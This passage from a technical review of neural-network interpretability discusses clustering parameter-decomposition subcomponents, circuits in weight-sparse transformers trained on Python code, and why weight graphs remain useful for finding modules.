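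A subcomponent belongs to one weight matrix, so a larger module has to be a group of them. In the toy models, the researchers could form these groups without an algorithm because they knew the structure. For the language model, they grouped subcomponents that were needed at the same time, rather than cutting a graph of connections. Their algorithm merges groups to reduce the cost

Σᵢ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

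where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of tokens for which group i is needed, and rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in it. The logarithm is the number of bits needed to name one group, and α sets the price of having to inspect large groups.

Suppose there are 1,024 groups, α is 1, and two single subcomponents are each needed for 100 tokens. If they are kept separate, their total is 2 × 100 × (10 + 1) = 2,200. Merging them lowers the total to about 100 × (10 + 2) = 1,200 if they are always needed together, and raises it to about 2,400 if they never are. Merging lowers the total when they are needed together on at least 17 of the 100 tokens.

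This is closer to the similarity graphs discussed earlier than to an n-cut, because it groups parts by when they are used and ignores how they are connected. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the groups, because most subcomponents were interpretable on their own, and they did not tune α carefully. They also built graphs of how subcomponents influence each other on particular prompts, but traced small parts of those graphs by hand.

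### Transformers with very few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) kept neurons as nodes but trained the network so that each neuron had only a few connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as many nodes as they could while keeping performance at a set level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

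The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. In general, the circuits did their tasks with all other nodes fixed at their average values, and removing a circuit's nodes severely harmed performance.

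These models had no known structure to recover, but the researchers used their understanding of a circuit to predict a mistake. One model computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging over all the preceding tokens, so a long list should dilute the signal. The model failed on longer lists, as did dense models of similar ability.

A compact circuit can still be a poor cluster. The four main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 edges, but the circuit uses only nine of them. If all edges have equal weight, edges that leave the circuit account for at least 64 per cent of its volume, close to the 70 per cent for an average cluster in the pruned MNIST networks trained with dropout. A partitioning algorithm could therefore miss a circuit that researchers understand completely. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many surviving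 weights have a meaning of their own, but that one weight can take part in many circuits.

Because these graphs are so sparse, a partition of one would also need to be compared with partitions of shuffled copies. Training these models is inefficient, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also trained sparse models to imitate existing dense ones, but those results are preliminary.

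### Why weight graphs are still useful

Building a weight graph requires only the weights, while the alternatives also need data and much more computation. For GPT-2 small, the Local Interaction Basis required activations from 51 million tokens, and its second step took about 24 hours of computing time on A100 GPUs. Parameter decomposition requires training thousands of subcomponents and a network to predict their importance. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces this computation by recovering only the parts used on a chosen set of inputs.

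A method that depends on data can also miss parts of a network. If a mechanism responds only to a rare phrase that is missing from the sample, PCA may discard the mechanism's directions because they never vary in the sample. The mechanism's weights would still appear in the weight graph.

Weight graphs can also show the effects of learning. Filan and colleagues found that pruned networks trained on random images they could not memorize had nearly the same n-cut as their shuffled copies (9.34 and 9.33). Networks that memorized a smaller random set had an n-cut of 8.75, compared with 9.15 for their shuffled copies. In VGG-16, lesioning clusters found from the weights did more damage than lesioning random groups.

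Wang also found the community of 30 attention heads from the weights alone, using a measure that avoids the dependence on coordinates. But the nodes of Wang's graph are still whole heads and neurons. In the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, the subcomponents of the attention layers typically spanned several heads, and no partition of whole heads could separate them.
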